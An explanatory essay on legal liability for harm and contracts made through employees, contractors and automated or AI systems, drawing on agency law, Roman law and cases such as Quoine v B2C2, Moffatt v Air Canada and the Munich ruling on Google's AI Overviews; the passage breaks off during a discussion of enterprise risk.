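# Liability and responsibility for acts delegated to agents, contractors and machines

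## Acting through another person or a tool

People and organisations do much of their work through other people and machines. A company acts through its staff, a household hires a builder, a farmer leaves a machine running unattended, and since late 2024 technology firms have offered AI systems that shop, make bookings and write software with little supervision. Lawyers and philosophers have long had to decide who is responsible when delegated work causes harm. Civil law determines who pays compensation, criminal law determines whom the state may punish, and moral philosophy concerns who deserves blame. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf someone or something acts, and the *delegate* is the person or thing that acts. Hard cases arise when the delegate made the choice that caused the damage, so that the principal can say, often truthfully, that they never told the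 delegate to do it.

One example illustrates most of the distinctions. A landowner wants an old beech taken down, but the tree falls the wrong way and crushes the neighbour's house. The damage is the same in each of four versions. In the first, she cuts the tree down with her own chainsaw. In the second, she sends her gardener, who is her employee, to do it. In the third, she hires a tree-felling firm at a fixed price and goes out for the day. In the fourth, she instructs a forestry robot to "clear the plot" and leaves it to work out which trees to fell, in what order and in which direction.

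### Who counts as an agent

The word *agent* causes much confusion in this field. Lord Herschell, an English judge, complained in 1897 that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused", and Kolt (2026) repeats the warning in *Governing AI Agents*, a study of software that plans and acts. In everyday speech an agent may be almost any go-between, including a dealer who buys a manufacturer's goods and resells them for his own profit.

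American lawyers start from a narrower definition, in section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made rules that courts follow by choice. The section defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, which carries a duty of loyalty. The relationship arises when one person shows that she agrees to have another act on her behalf and under her control, and the other person consents.

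Both the principal and the agent must assent. Their consent can be informal or implied (Kleinberger, 2011, *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*), so a gardener who nods and picks up the saw has agreed. Acting *on behalf of* the principal means representing her, with the power to change her legal position towards other people. DeMott, who served as the Restatement's Reporter, describes the agent in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) as an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries are substitutes who use their own judgement about what is good for the person they serve. An agent must interpret instructions as he reasonably thinks the principal would now want. *Control* means that the principal has the power or right to give new instructions along the way. She can also end the agent's authority, even if doing so breaks a contract with him.

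An agent can breach the duty of loyalty even when he delivers what the principal asked for at the price she named. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for the full $10,000 and keeps the difference.

If any element is missing, there is no agency. DeMott's main example is *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). California's officials had declined to defend a ballot measure against same-sex marriage, so its private sponsors tried to appeal in their place, claiming to be agents of the state. The US Supreme Court rejected that claim. The majority wrote that the sponsors "answer to no one"; nobody could instruct them, and they owed the state no loyalty. Parties also cannot avoid agency by calling their relationship something else. DeMott reports in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that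 courts disregard a clause disclaiming agency if the rest of the contract creates it.

The gardener is an agent in this sense because the definition includes employees. The felling firm is an *independent contractor* because it has promised a result and controls how it does the work. A contractor can also be an agent, as a lawyer or an auction house usually is. If the landowner lets the firm sell the timber in her name, it becomes her agent for the sale. The chainsaw is a *tool*, a thing that a person acts through and that has no legal standing of its own. The Restatement's commentary also classes computer programs as tools, calling them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", but it qualifies this with "at present", and scholars dispute whether the classification should last.

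Outside the law, "agent" has broader meanings. Economists generally follow Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who in 1976 defined an agent as anyone a principal engages to perform a service that involves delegating some decisions. Philosophers attribute agency to a being with purposes and desires. In computing, Riedl and Desai define an AI agent as an artificial entity that acts on an objective to change its surroundings, in a loop where each change may supply new input. Kolt defines AI agents by their capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) expressly includes drones, vehicles and robots if they select their actions without a human approving each one.

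The landowner's robot is therefore an AI agent, and an engineer would readily call it one, though nobody calls the chainsaw an agent. An economist would call the felling firm an agent, but a lawyer usually would not for the felling itself.

Riedl and Desai find that the legal and computing senses of "agent" are closest on the problem of incomplete instructions. An instruction such as "Clear the plot" omits nearly all the details, which a person or a program must then fill in. The two senses differ on consent. A human agent agrees to the principal's control and knows that he may have to pay, or even face prosecution, for overstepping it. Software does not consent and has nothing to lose. Calling the robot an AI agent therefore describes how it works but does not settle who must pay for the house.

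### Three routes to liability

A court can make someone pay the neighbour by any of three routes, and more than one may be open at once.

*Personal fault* is liability for one's own wrong, most often carelessness. If the landowner uses her own chainsaw, she is liable if she misjudges the lean of the trunk or cuts it badly. She can still be personally at fault when she hands the job over, because a principal can be careless in choosing, instructing or supervising a delegate. DeMott gives the example of a burglar-alarm company that hired a known violent felon as a door-to-door salesman, who then kidnapped a prospective customer. The company's liability rested on its own choice of salesman. The landowner is in a similar position if she sends a gardener who has never felled a tree, picks a firm she knows is incompetent, or sets the robot loose beside an occupied house with a three-word instruction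 and no one watching.

*Vicarious liability* is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relation to that person. Holmes, in *Early Forms of Liability*, the opening lecture of *The Common Law* (1881), gives the example of a baker's driver who runs somebody down while delivering hot rolls. The baker must pay even if he proves that he took the greatest possible care in choosing the driver. Likewise, the landowner must pay for the gardener's mistake even if she trained him well and marked the line of fall with a rope.

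Vicarious liability has two conditions. First, the delegate must have committed a wrong. If a gardener fells a beech and it falls the wrong way because of hidden rot that no careful worker could have found, the gardener did nothing wrong, so his employer is not vicariously liable. Second, the relationship must be of the right kind. Employment normally qualifies, but hiring an independent firm normally does not. The firm is itself an employer, so it is liable for its own crew's wrongs.

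*Strict liability* requires no proof that anyone was at fault. Holmes's example is the owner of an animal known to be fierce, who is liable if it escapes, even if he guarded it properly. Courts do not usually apply strict liability to ordinary tree-felling, so it adds little to the human versions of the accident. It matters more for the robot. Many legal systems already hold manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. Blycha and colleagues write that it is an open legal question whether the person who deploys an AI agent should bear a similar burden.

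An owner also cannot be vicariously liable for a robot's acts, because a machine that owes no legal duties cannot commit a wrong that could pass to its owner. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, reasoned from the same premise in its July 2026 statement on AI harms. As the law firm Freshfields summarises it, AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on persons.

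Suppose the gardener and the robot make the same bad cut. The neighbour can hold the gardener's employer liable by proving that the gardener was careless. To hold the robot's owner liable, the neighbour must prove that some person was careless or rely on a rule of strict liability that covers the case. A principal who replaces a worker with a machine may therefore be harder to sue in this respect, though she still has a duty to choose and supervise with care.

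### Four meanings of "responsible"

All of this concerns civil liability, the duty to compensate. A person can owe compensation without having done anything wrong, and an insurer can pay it for them. People who ask who was responsible for the house may mean something other than who owes compensation.

They may mean criminal guilt, which the state punishes and for which it normally has to prove a guilty mind: intention, knowledge, recklessness or, for some offences, negligence. A crushed roof will seldom lead to a prosecution, but if the neighbour was asleep upstairs and died, investigators would want to know who realised, or should have realised, that someone was at home. The landowner is not guilty of her gardener's crime merely because she has to pay for his mistake.

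Moral responsibility depends on whether someone deserves blame, regardless of what a court can prove. Suppose the landowner wanted the house flattened and lied to the gardener about which way the beech would fall. She is to blame, and the gardener deserves no blame if he had no reason to doubt her, even though he felled the tree.

Accountability means having to explain what happened and face consequences for it. The director of the felling firm, who was in an office thirty miles away, may have to answer to a safety inspector for the crew's training and may lose the job over it, even without a finding that the director was personally at fault.

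The answers differ most when a worker is careless but the employer was careful. The employer pays for the harm and may have to explain herself, but she has committed no crime and, on most views, deserves no blame. Holmes found it remarkable how often the law makes someone pay heavily for what another person did.

### The maxim and the Roman rules

The traditional justification is the Latin maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se*, "one who acts through another acts himself." This is true of the chainsaw but a fiction when applied to the gardener, who has a mind of his own and whom the neighbour can also sue. The maxim is also too broad, because the landowner acts "through" the felling firm in the ordinary sense, yet she is not normally liable for its mistakes. It does express a policy, however. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law enables principals to act through agents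 and also keeps them from escaping the consequences of that choice.

Holmes distrusted the usual reasons for holding employers liable for harm their employees cause. He gave the example of a baker who is blamed for employing a bad driver. If the baker proves that he chose the driver carefully, the reason changes, and he is told that victims need a defendant who can pay. This shift suggested to Holmes that the rule had outlived its original purpose, which he looked for in Roman law.

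Roman households relied on slaves, whom the law treated as property, to act for them. Slaves could bargain, steal and disobey, but nobody could sue them. The Twelve Tables, the Roman code of 451 BC, required the owner of an animal that did damage to hand it over or pay. The same rule covered wrongs by slaves and by children under a father's power. Lawyers call the handover *noxal surrender*. If a slave had dropped the beech on the house, his master could have paid for the repairs or given the slave to the neighbour.

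Roman jurists explained surrender of the slave as a cap on the master's loss, because it would be unjust for a slave's misdeed to cost the owner more than the slave was worth. Holmes thought instead that surrender came first, as revenge on the body that had done the harm, and that payment began as a way to buy off the revenge. His best evidence is that the claim followed the slave. A later buyer who had nothing to do with the wrong had to pay or surrender him, and a slave who had since been freed answered for himself. If liability had rested on the master's failure to control the slave, the victim would have sued whoever was master at the time of the wrong. In *Delicts by Slaves*, a chapter of *The Roman Law of Slavery*, Buckland also traces the system to private vengeance.

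Elsewhere, people applied the same idea to things with no will. In ninth-century England, King Alfred's laws provided that if a tree killed a man while he was working with others, and his fellow worker had not intended it, the dead man's kin should receive the tree and remove it from the land within thirty nights. An old Scottish law book, which Holmes quotes, made finer distinctions. If a headstrong horse carried its rider into the water and he drowned, the king took the horse. If the rider had spurred a tame horse into the water, the fault was his and the horse was not forfeited. A mill whose wheel killed someone was not forfeited either, because a lifeless thing could not commit a felony.

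Roman law meanwhile began to make masters personally liable for certain wrongs that their slaves committed with their knowledge, and the owner of a pack-mule liable for harm caused by overloading it. Later, shipowners and innkeepers had to answer for wrongs by those they employed on board or in the tavern, even if they did not know of the wrongs and even if the wrongdoer was free. Holmes regarded this rule as the turning point because it was the first to make one person answer for the wrong of another who could also be sued. He attributed it to the exceptional trust that travellers had to place in carriers and innkeepers. Some jurists instead said that the owner was at fault for employing bad men, a reason general enough to extend to every employer. Holmes believed that it did extend that far, though he admitted that he could not say whether the English rule developed entirely in England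 or reached its final form under Roman influence.

For debts, the master's liability depended on what he had told the slave to do. If a slave made a contract on his master's orders, the master owed the whole amount. Whoever took a ship's profits also owed in full what its captain borrowed as captain, and a shop's owner owed in full what its manager borrowed in running it, whether the captain or manager was a slave or a free man. Without such an order or appointment, the master owed only what he had gained from the deal and, beyond that, whatever the *peculium* could cover, a fund that the slave managed as if it were his own. If a slave borrowed ten gold pieces without orders, paid five to his master's creditor and squandered the rest, the master owed the five he had gained, and the lender could recover the other five only as far as the peculium would cover them.

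## When a delegate's deals and statements bind the principal

Modern law on contracts made through other people starts from what the principal ordered and whom she appointed, as the Roman rules on a slave's debts did. Lawyers call an agent's power to bind a principal *authority*. An agent with authority can sign a contract that binds the principal and the other side, usually without becoming a party himself.

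These rules differ from the rules on accidents because a contract depends on consent. A dealer who signs a contract with the landowner's gardener is claiming that she agreed to it through him, so the dealer must point to something she said or did that shows it. The neighbour with a beech on his roof can claim without showing that anyone agreed to anything.

### Actual and apparent authority

*Actual authority* comes from what the principal communicates to the agent. Under the American Restatement, the agent has actual authority to take a step if he reasonably believes, from her words or conduct towards him, that she wants him to take it. The authority is *express* when she states it in words, such as "buy a second-hand tractor and spend at most $10,000". It is *implied* when the step is a usual or necessary part of the task. The gardener may inspect the tractor, sign the transfer papers and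 arrange delivery, though she mentioned none of these. He may not also buy a trailer just because one is on offer.

*Apparent authority* comes from what the principal communicates to the third party. The dealer must reasonably believe that the gardener can sign for her, and that belief must come from something she said or did. She may have written to the dealer, paid without complaint for earlier purchases the gardener made in her name, or given him a job, such as purchasing manager, that normally includes that authority. The gardener's own assurance is not enough, or any stranger could bind her by claiming to represent her.

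A private limit does not reduce apparent authority. The Australian law firm Thomson Geer writes in *Agency reimagined* (2026) that internal policies and instructions are irrelevant unless third parties have been told of them. The usual justification is that the landowner can easily tell the dealer about her limit, whereas the dealer would struggle to discover it.

### A buyer who overspends

Suppose the gardener, who has a $10,000 limit, signs a contract in the landowner's name to buy a tractor for $14,000. The tractor's market value is $11,000.

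If the dealer knew of the limit, the contract does not bind her, because the gardener had no actual authority to spend so much and the dealer could not reasonably have believed that he had. The dealer keeps the tractor but normally has no claim against the gardener for the lost sale. An agent who signs for someone else impliedly promises that he has authority, but that promise does not protect a person who knows the agent lacks it.

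If the dealer did not know, the outcome depends on how the landowner had presented the gardener. If she had written, "My gardener will pick a tractor and sign for me," he had apparent authority, and she owes $14,000 for a machine worth $11,000. She can claim the $3,000 difference from the gardener because he broke his duty to stay within his instructions.

If the landowner had never been in touch with the dealer, and he had simply taken the gardener's word, she would owe nothing. Gardeners do not ordinarily buy tractors for their employers, so his job alone would not justify the dealer's belief that he had authority. The dealer would have to sue the gardener on his implied promise of authority. Damages would put the dealer where he would have been if the promise had been true, with $14,000 instead of an $11,000 tractor, so the gardener would owe him $3,000. In both versions, the gardener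 bears the loss if he can pay it. If he cannot, apparent authority determines whether the landowner or the dealer bears it.

The landowner can also adopt the deal afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. If she learns the price and keeps the tractor, she owes the full $14,000, even if the dealer had known her limit all along. She cannot keep it for $10,000, because ratification covers the whole contract or none of it. She ratifies only if she knows the important facts. If the gardener told her he had paid $9,500 and she used the tractor for a week before the invoice arrived, she has not ratified and can send it back. She must also ratify before the dealer withdraws. Ratification normally ends her claim against the gardener, unless she kept the tractor only to limit her loss.

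The gardener might also sign in his own name and never mention her. She is then an *undisclosed principal*. If he stays within the limit, she and the dealer can still enforce the contract against each other. The gardener is also a party to the contract, so the dealer can sue him for the price.

Cases where the agent exceeds his limit are harder here, because a dealer who believes he is selling to the gardener has formed no belief about anyone's authority. English judges have given two answers that fit together awkwardly. In *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), brewers bought a beerhouse and left the old owner in charge, with his name still over the door. They forbade him to buy cigars on credit, but he did so anyway, and the court made the brewers pay because such purchases were usual for a manager of that kind of house. The result is close to the Roman rule for shop managers, and lawyers have criticised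 it ever since. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a merchant who had permission to buy wheat at a set price bought it in his own name at a higher price. The firm he was buying for approved the purchase the next day but later refused the wheat. The House of Lords held that the firm owed nothing, because nobody can ratify a contract that the buyer never claimed to be making for them. The current American Restatement allows an undisclosed principal to ratify.

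### Contracts that no person reviews

Suppose the landowner instead gives the errand to purchasing software, with her payment details and the same limit, and the software accepts an offer at $14,000. Someone might doubt that there is a contract, since nobody on her side read the terms.

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A person can also form a contract by interacting with another party's program. The term "electronic agent" is misleading, because the official commentary treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it.

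International texts take the same position. According to a United Nations paper, express recognition of automated contracting dates back to a 2005 convention on electronic communications, though some national laws recognised it well before then. In July 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, went further and adopted a framework that covers contracts made with AI techniques and deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) is a template and has no force until a state enacts it.

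Article 7 of UNCITRAL's published template lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action to a person. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. That person cannot avoid attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

The idea that a computer's acts are its owner's acts dates back to at least 1972, when a US federal appeals court decided *State Farm v. Bockhorst*. A driver had an accident after his policy lapsed, and his insurer's computer then reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. The insurer blamed the computer, but the court held the insurer to the policy, reasoning that a computer works only from the information and directions that people give it.

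Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, defend the same approach for modern systems. Under what they call the instrumentality principle, software, however sophisticated, is an extension of its user's acts, so courts need not classify it as an agent or give it legal personality. They argue that a parent who lets a child shop online may have to honour the purchases, because even a young agent can understand the task and consent to it, whereas the computer the child uses is not an agent because it is not a person.

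Under this approach, the software binds the landowner more easily than the gardener did. If the seller did not know about the limit, the landowner owes $14,000 even if she had never been in touch with the seller, because placing the order through her own software counts as her own act. She also has no gardener from whom to recover the $3,000, though she may have a claim against the software's supplier if their contract allows one. Using a machine therefore usually makes it easier to hold the owner to a contract, although it can make it harder to sue her over an accident.

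### Quoine v. B2C2

Attribution determines whose contract it is, but a party can sometimes still escape a contract because of a mistake. The law of mistake depends on what people knew. The leading case on applying it to machines involved Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore.

One of Quoine's programs supplied the exchange with buy and sell orders based on prices elsewhere. On 19 April 2017, after staff had failed to make necessary changes to Quoine's systems, that program stopped producing new orders for trades between two cryptocurrencies, ether and bitcoin. B2C2, a trading firm, used its own software on the exchange. With too few orders from which to calculate a price, this software used a price that its programmer had set for such occasions, 10 bitcoin for one ether. That was about 250 times the going rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin.

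Quoine's platform meanwhile calculated that two other customers no longer had enough security for their loans. It automatically closed their positions by buying ether at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when it would have received about 12 at the going rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms made completed orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

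In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Quoine argued before the Singapore International Commercial Court that its customers' contracts with B2C2 were void for *unilateral mistake*. This doctrine lets a party escape a contract if they were mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. But computer programs had made the trades, and no human on either side knew about them when they happened. The court compared the programs to a kitchen blender or a robot that assembles cars, which do what they are set to do. The programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input would always produce the same output. The judge therefore considered what B2C2's programmer, who had chosen the outputs, knew when he wrote the software.

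The Singapore Court of Appeal, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), agreed by four judges to one that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. According to *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, by the law firm WongPartnership, a court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that mistake. The appeal judges also extended the period over which the programmer's knowledge is assessed, from the time of programming until the contract is formed. A programmer who learns of a fault during that period and leaves the software running can therefore no longer rely on having been unaware of it when he wrote the program.

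B2C2's programmer passed the test because the courts accepted that he had set the 10-bitcoin price mainly to protect the firm when the market was thin, not to trap people making mistakes. B2C2 therefore kept its claim to the profit, which the law firm RPC calls a windfall in *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021).

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Any trader who saw a price 250 times the market rate would have realised that something had gone badly wrong.

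The majority's test is hard to apply to a system whose outputs nobody wrote. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) describes the ruling as one about deterministic algorithms, and the reasoning depends on that. The programmer's knowledge was relevant because he had typed in the price of 10. If a trained model had arrived at the same price, its developers would not have known of the price, let alone of a mistake by whoever accepted it. The firm using the model might not have known either. Applied literally, the test would then always favour the side with the machine, and would give it more protection if its staff understood the machine less.

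B2C2 would have been in a weaker position with a human trader. An employee watching the bitcoin come in would have known about the error, and the law generally treats what an agent knows about his work as known to the principal. Software has no knowledge that a court can attribute to the company using it.

Courts could partly close the gap by looking at the deployer's knowledge instead of the programmer's. Someone chose the model, wrote its instructions and perhaps received alerts while it traded. An instruction to look for other people's pricing errors would be good evidence of intent to exploit them, and the longer period set by the Court of Appeal would let courts also consider an alert that somebody ignored. This approach still fails where nobody was watching. Mance's question avoids that problem because it applies to any trade, whether a person, a fixed formula or a trained model produced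 it. But it would leave traders with less certainty, since a court might later undo a completed deal because the price looked too good.

### What a company's chatbot tells customers

A delegate can also cost the principal money by giving wrong information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot replied that a traveller who had already flown could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt booked, flew and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the claim.

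British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to $10 more than the total the tribunal used, so Moffatt seems to have been slightly underpaid.)

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The case is famous for the separate-entity argument, but the airline may not have put it in those words. Later writers often quote the phrase as the airline's own, as Schneier (2026) does in *AI and Liability*.

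The argument would have been weak even if a person had written the reply, because an employer does not escape liability for what its enquiry staff tell customers by pointing out that someone else said it. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website and saw no difference between a wrong answer in a chat window and one on a fixed page, so he did not need to decide what sort of delegate a chatbot is. California has since gone further with AB 316, a statute that bars defendants from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

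The claim against Air Canada was for *negligent misrepresentation*, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which is personal fault. It did not hold that a company guarantees everything its chatbot says. An airline that could prove careful testing and prompt correction might have a defence, but Air Canada offered no such proof and did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used.

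Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, the sum was very small and the customer had no lawyer. The case matters because Rivers, who decided it, had so little difficulty dealing with the chatbot.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

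Moffatt was a customer who had relied on what he read. Two Munich publishers complained instead about statements Google's software had generated about them for other people to read.

Google's AI Overviews are short AI-generated texts that appear with the search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" to anyone who entered the name of the publishers' online shop. Choosing it produced an overview that began "Yes", linked the publishers to dubious practices and subscription traps, and advised readers how to protect themselves. The system had mixed the publishers up with other companies. The first source listed in the overview, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers.

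Their lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and the lawyers resubmitted the complaint through Google's online form. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text.

On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court Munich I granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers did not have to prove fault, because under German law a court can order someone who unlawfully interferes with another's rights to stop, whether or not they were careless.

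The outcome depended on the type of interference. A *direct interferer* causes the harm by its own conduct, while an *indirect interferer* contributes to harm that somebody else does. Germany's highest civil court has long treated search engines as indirect interferers, which must act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Google mainly argued that an overview is still a search result, because the engine automatically displays other people's information and Google does not adopt that information as its own.

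The court rejected this on three grounds. First, the overviews did more than list links. They answered the query, evaluated the search results and arranged them under headings, in their own words. Second, and most important to the judges, the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, including the supposed connection with the other companies. Third, treating overviews as search results would leave a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims, and if Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, nobody would be liable for the rest.

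The judges based Google's responsibility on its control of the system. Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it had to accept the output as its own. This reasoning applies whether or not anyone at Google expected the false claims, and in this respect it resembles article 7 of the UNCITRAL template.

Google also argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered with a rule from press law, under which a newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article corrects it. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check them. Google claimed that such liability could make AI in search unworkable, but offered no evidence. The older rulings had protected search engines because people could not find their way around the internet without them,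 and the court saw no such need for overviews. Last, Google pointed out that the text had changed after further machine learning. The court thought the system could produce similar claims again, and Google had given no binding promise to prevent it.

The judges left open whether Google's duty to check a statement begins only when someone complains about it. They did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the patent and trademark firm Grünecker, suggests that the duties after a complaint may matter more to search companies than the attribution itself, because the court refused to limit those duties to obvious violations.

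Some of the overview's claims about the publishers were opinions, which German law protects strongly. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication that read the full reasoning, the court gave that protection less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they expressed no person's conviction. This seems to conflict with the court's treatment of the overview as Google's own statement when it decided who was liable. The two positions can be reconciled, since a company may be responsible for a product without believing what the product generates, but a higher court may want a fuller explanation.

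The judgment granted interim relief and was not final when issued. Google told reporters in June that it would appeal. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026), it described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors", not how overviews work in general. No appeal ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026. Under German procedure, interim cases cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, so this one can go no further than Munich's higher regional court unless the publishers and Google also fight a full lawsuit.

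A Berlin court ruled for Google four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume maker had complained that overviews used its trademarks to direct shoppers to cheaper imitations. The court held that users would see the texts as a search format, not as Google's own advertising. The law firm SKW Schwarz, in *KI Flash* (2026), argues that the two rulings need not conflict. The Berlin overviews mostly restated the search results, with a link for each statement, while the Munich ones included accusations that were not in the results. The legal questions also differed, because a company can display a trademark without using it to sell anything.

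The Federal Court of Justice may take up the issue through an appeal in a different case. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* places the Munich ruling in a line of German rulings under different statutes. In one of them, the higher regional court in Hamm applied unfair-competition law and permitted a further appeal.

### Binding a company to an obvious error

If a company is responsible for whatever its system produces, a customer could seemingly hold an airline to a one-dollar fare to Tokyo because a chatbot offered it. Grünecker raises a related concern about search, where treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could greatly widen liability and push companies to suppress too much. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis in which the overviews were right 91 per cent of the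 time, which at Google's scale still leaves a great many wrong answers.

Contract law already deals with the one-dollar fare through its rules on mistake. In January 2003, an employee of a Singapore online shop accidentally priced a laser printer at S$66 instead of S$3,854. Orders for thousands of printers came in, and the website automatically confirmed them. Six buyers, who had ordered 1,606 printers between them, sued when the shop refused to deliver. The courts treated the automated confirmations as the shop's own, but ruled against the buyers because they found that the buyers had known the price was a mistake.

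The UNCITRAL template contains a similar rule for automated systems. Under Article 8, when the party responsible for an automated action could not reasonably have expected it, the other party cannot rely on the action if they knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. The rule depends on what the parties knew or could have expected, so nobody has to find out what a programmer was thinking. It would suit a case like Quoine better than the majority's test did, and it would also protect the landowner if the seller knew about her software's $10,000 limit.

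This defence protects companies only from errors that the other side could recognise. The false refund rule in Moffatt's case was plausible, and he had no reason to suspect it. American contract law also limits the defence for a party who knew that its information was incomplete and went ahead anyway. If a company puts a chatbot in front of customers knowing that some of its answers will be wrong, a court may be reluctant to excuse it from a believable but costly one. Schneier would welcome that result. He argues that if AI excused mistakes that a company would have to pay for when a human employee made them, companies would have a reason to replace employees with AI just to avoid paying.

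The law of mistake does not help Google against the publishers, because they had no contract with it and were not the ones misled. The overviews in the Munich case accused a real company of a common type of fraud and cited a law firm, so readers could believe the accusation. A claim too absurd for any reader to believe might do the publishers' reputation little harm.

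## When an employer pays for an employee's wrong

When an employee causes an accident and the employer was careful, the injured person has to rely on vicarious liability to recover from the employer. Courts assess such claims in two stages, and the claimant must succeed at both. They first look at the relationship between the wrongdoer and the defendant, which normally has to be employment, and then at the link between the wrong and the job.

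The claimant must also have been able to sue the employee himself. In *Imperial Chemical Industries v Shatwell* (1965), two brothers who set off explosives in a quarry tested their detonators in the open, although safety regulations required them to take shelter. The explosion injured both. George Shatwell sued their employer for his brother James's part in it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim because George had freely accepted the risk and so could not have sued James.

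Australia's High Court has said that vicarious liability attributes the employee's liability to the employer, but not the employee's fault (Australian Government Solicitor, *Legal update no. 326*, 2024). The employee remains liable too, though the claimant can recover the loss only once. By contrast, when an agent makes a contract for a principal, the law treats the agent's act as the principal's own.

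### Detours and frolics

A baker's driver who runs somebody down while delivering rolls is plainly doing his job, but the link to the job is less clear when an employee strays from the task. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a man sued after a cart driven by the defendant's servant knocked him down. Baron Parke, the judge, said the master must pay even if the servant was going out of his way, as long as he was on the master's business, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own". The UK Supreme Court still treated those words as the basic principle in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020).

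Lawyers call the smaller departure a *detour*. If the gardener is driving the landowner's van to collect a chainsaw, goes two streets out of his way for a sandwich and hits a cyclist, the landowner will probably have to pay. If he skips the errand and hits the cyclist while driving sixty miles to the coast for a swim, she probably will not. In cases between these, courts weigh the distance, the time and what the driver was trying to do, and they do not always agree on when a frolic ends and the job resumes.

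Section 7.07 of the American Restatement states this as a rule about *scope of employment*. An employee acts within the scope when he performs work the employer assigned or does something subject to the employer's control. He acts outside it when the act is part of an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Mixed motives do not take him outside the scope. A nightclub bouncer who throws out a troublemaker with needless force, partly because he enjoys it, is still within the scope because he is also serving the club. If he meets the same man at a bus stop on his day off and punches him for purely personal reasons, he is outside it.

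### Risks that come with the business

If an employer's liability depends on the employee's purpose, a victim has little recourse when the employee had no intelligible purpose. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard ship was under repair in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn. A seaman named Lane came back drunk from shore leave at night and, for no reason anyone could discover, turned wheels on the dock wall, opening valves that let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks, and part of the dock sank.

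Judge Henry Friendly, writing for a federal appeals court, accepted that Lane had not been trying to serve the government, but held the government liable anyway. He thought a business could not fairly disclaim accidents characteristic of its activities. Sailors go ashore and drink, and this crew had to cross the dock to get back to their ship. Liability did not require anyone to have foreseen that one of them would turn those particular wheels. Friendly said the government would not have had to pay if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, or if he had recognised a dockyard guard as his wife's lover and shot him. Neither harm would have come from the special risks of keeping a crewed ship in someone else's dock.

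The idea became known as *enterprise risk*, and the Supreme Court of Canada developed it further in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999). A charity that ran homes for emotionally troubled children had unknowingly hired a paedophile, who abused a boy in its care. Staff took the place of parents, and their duties included bathing the children and putting them to bed.

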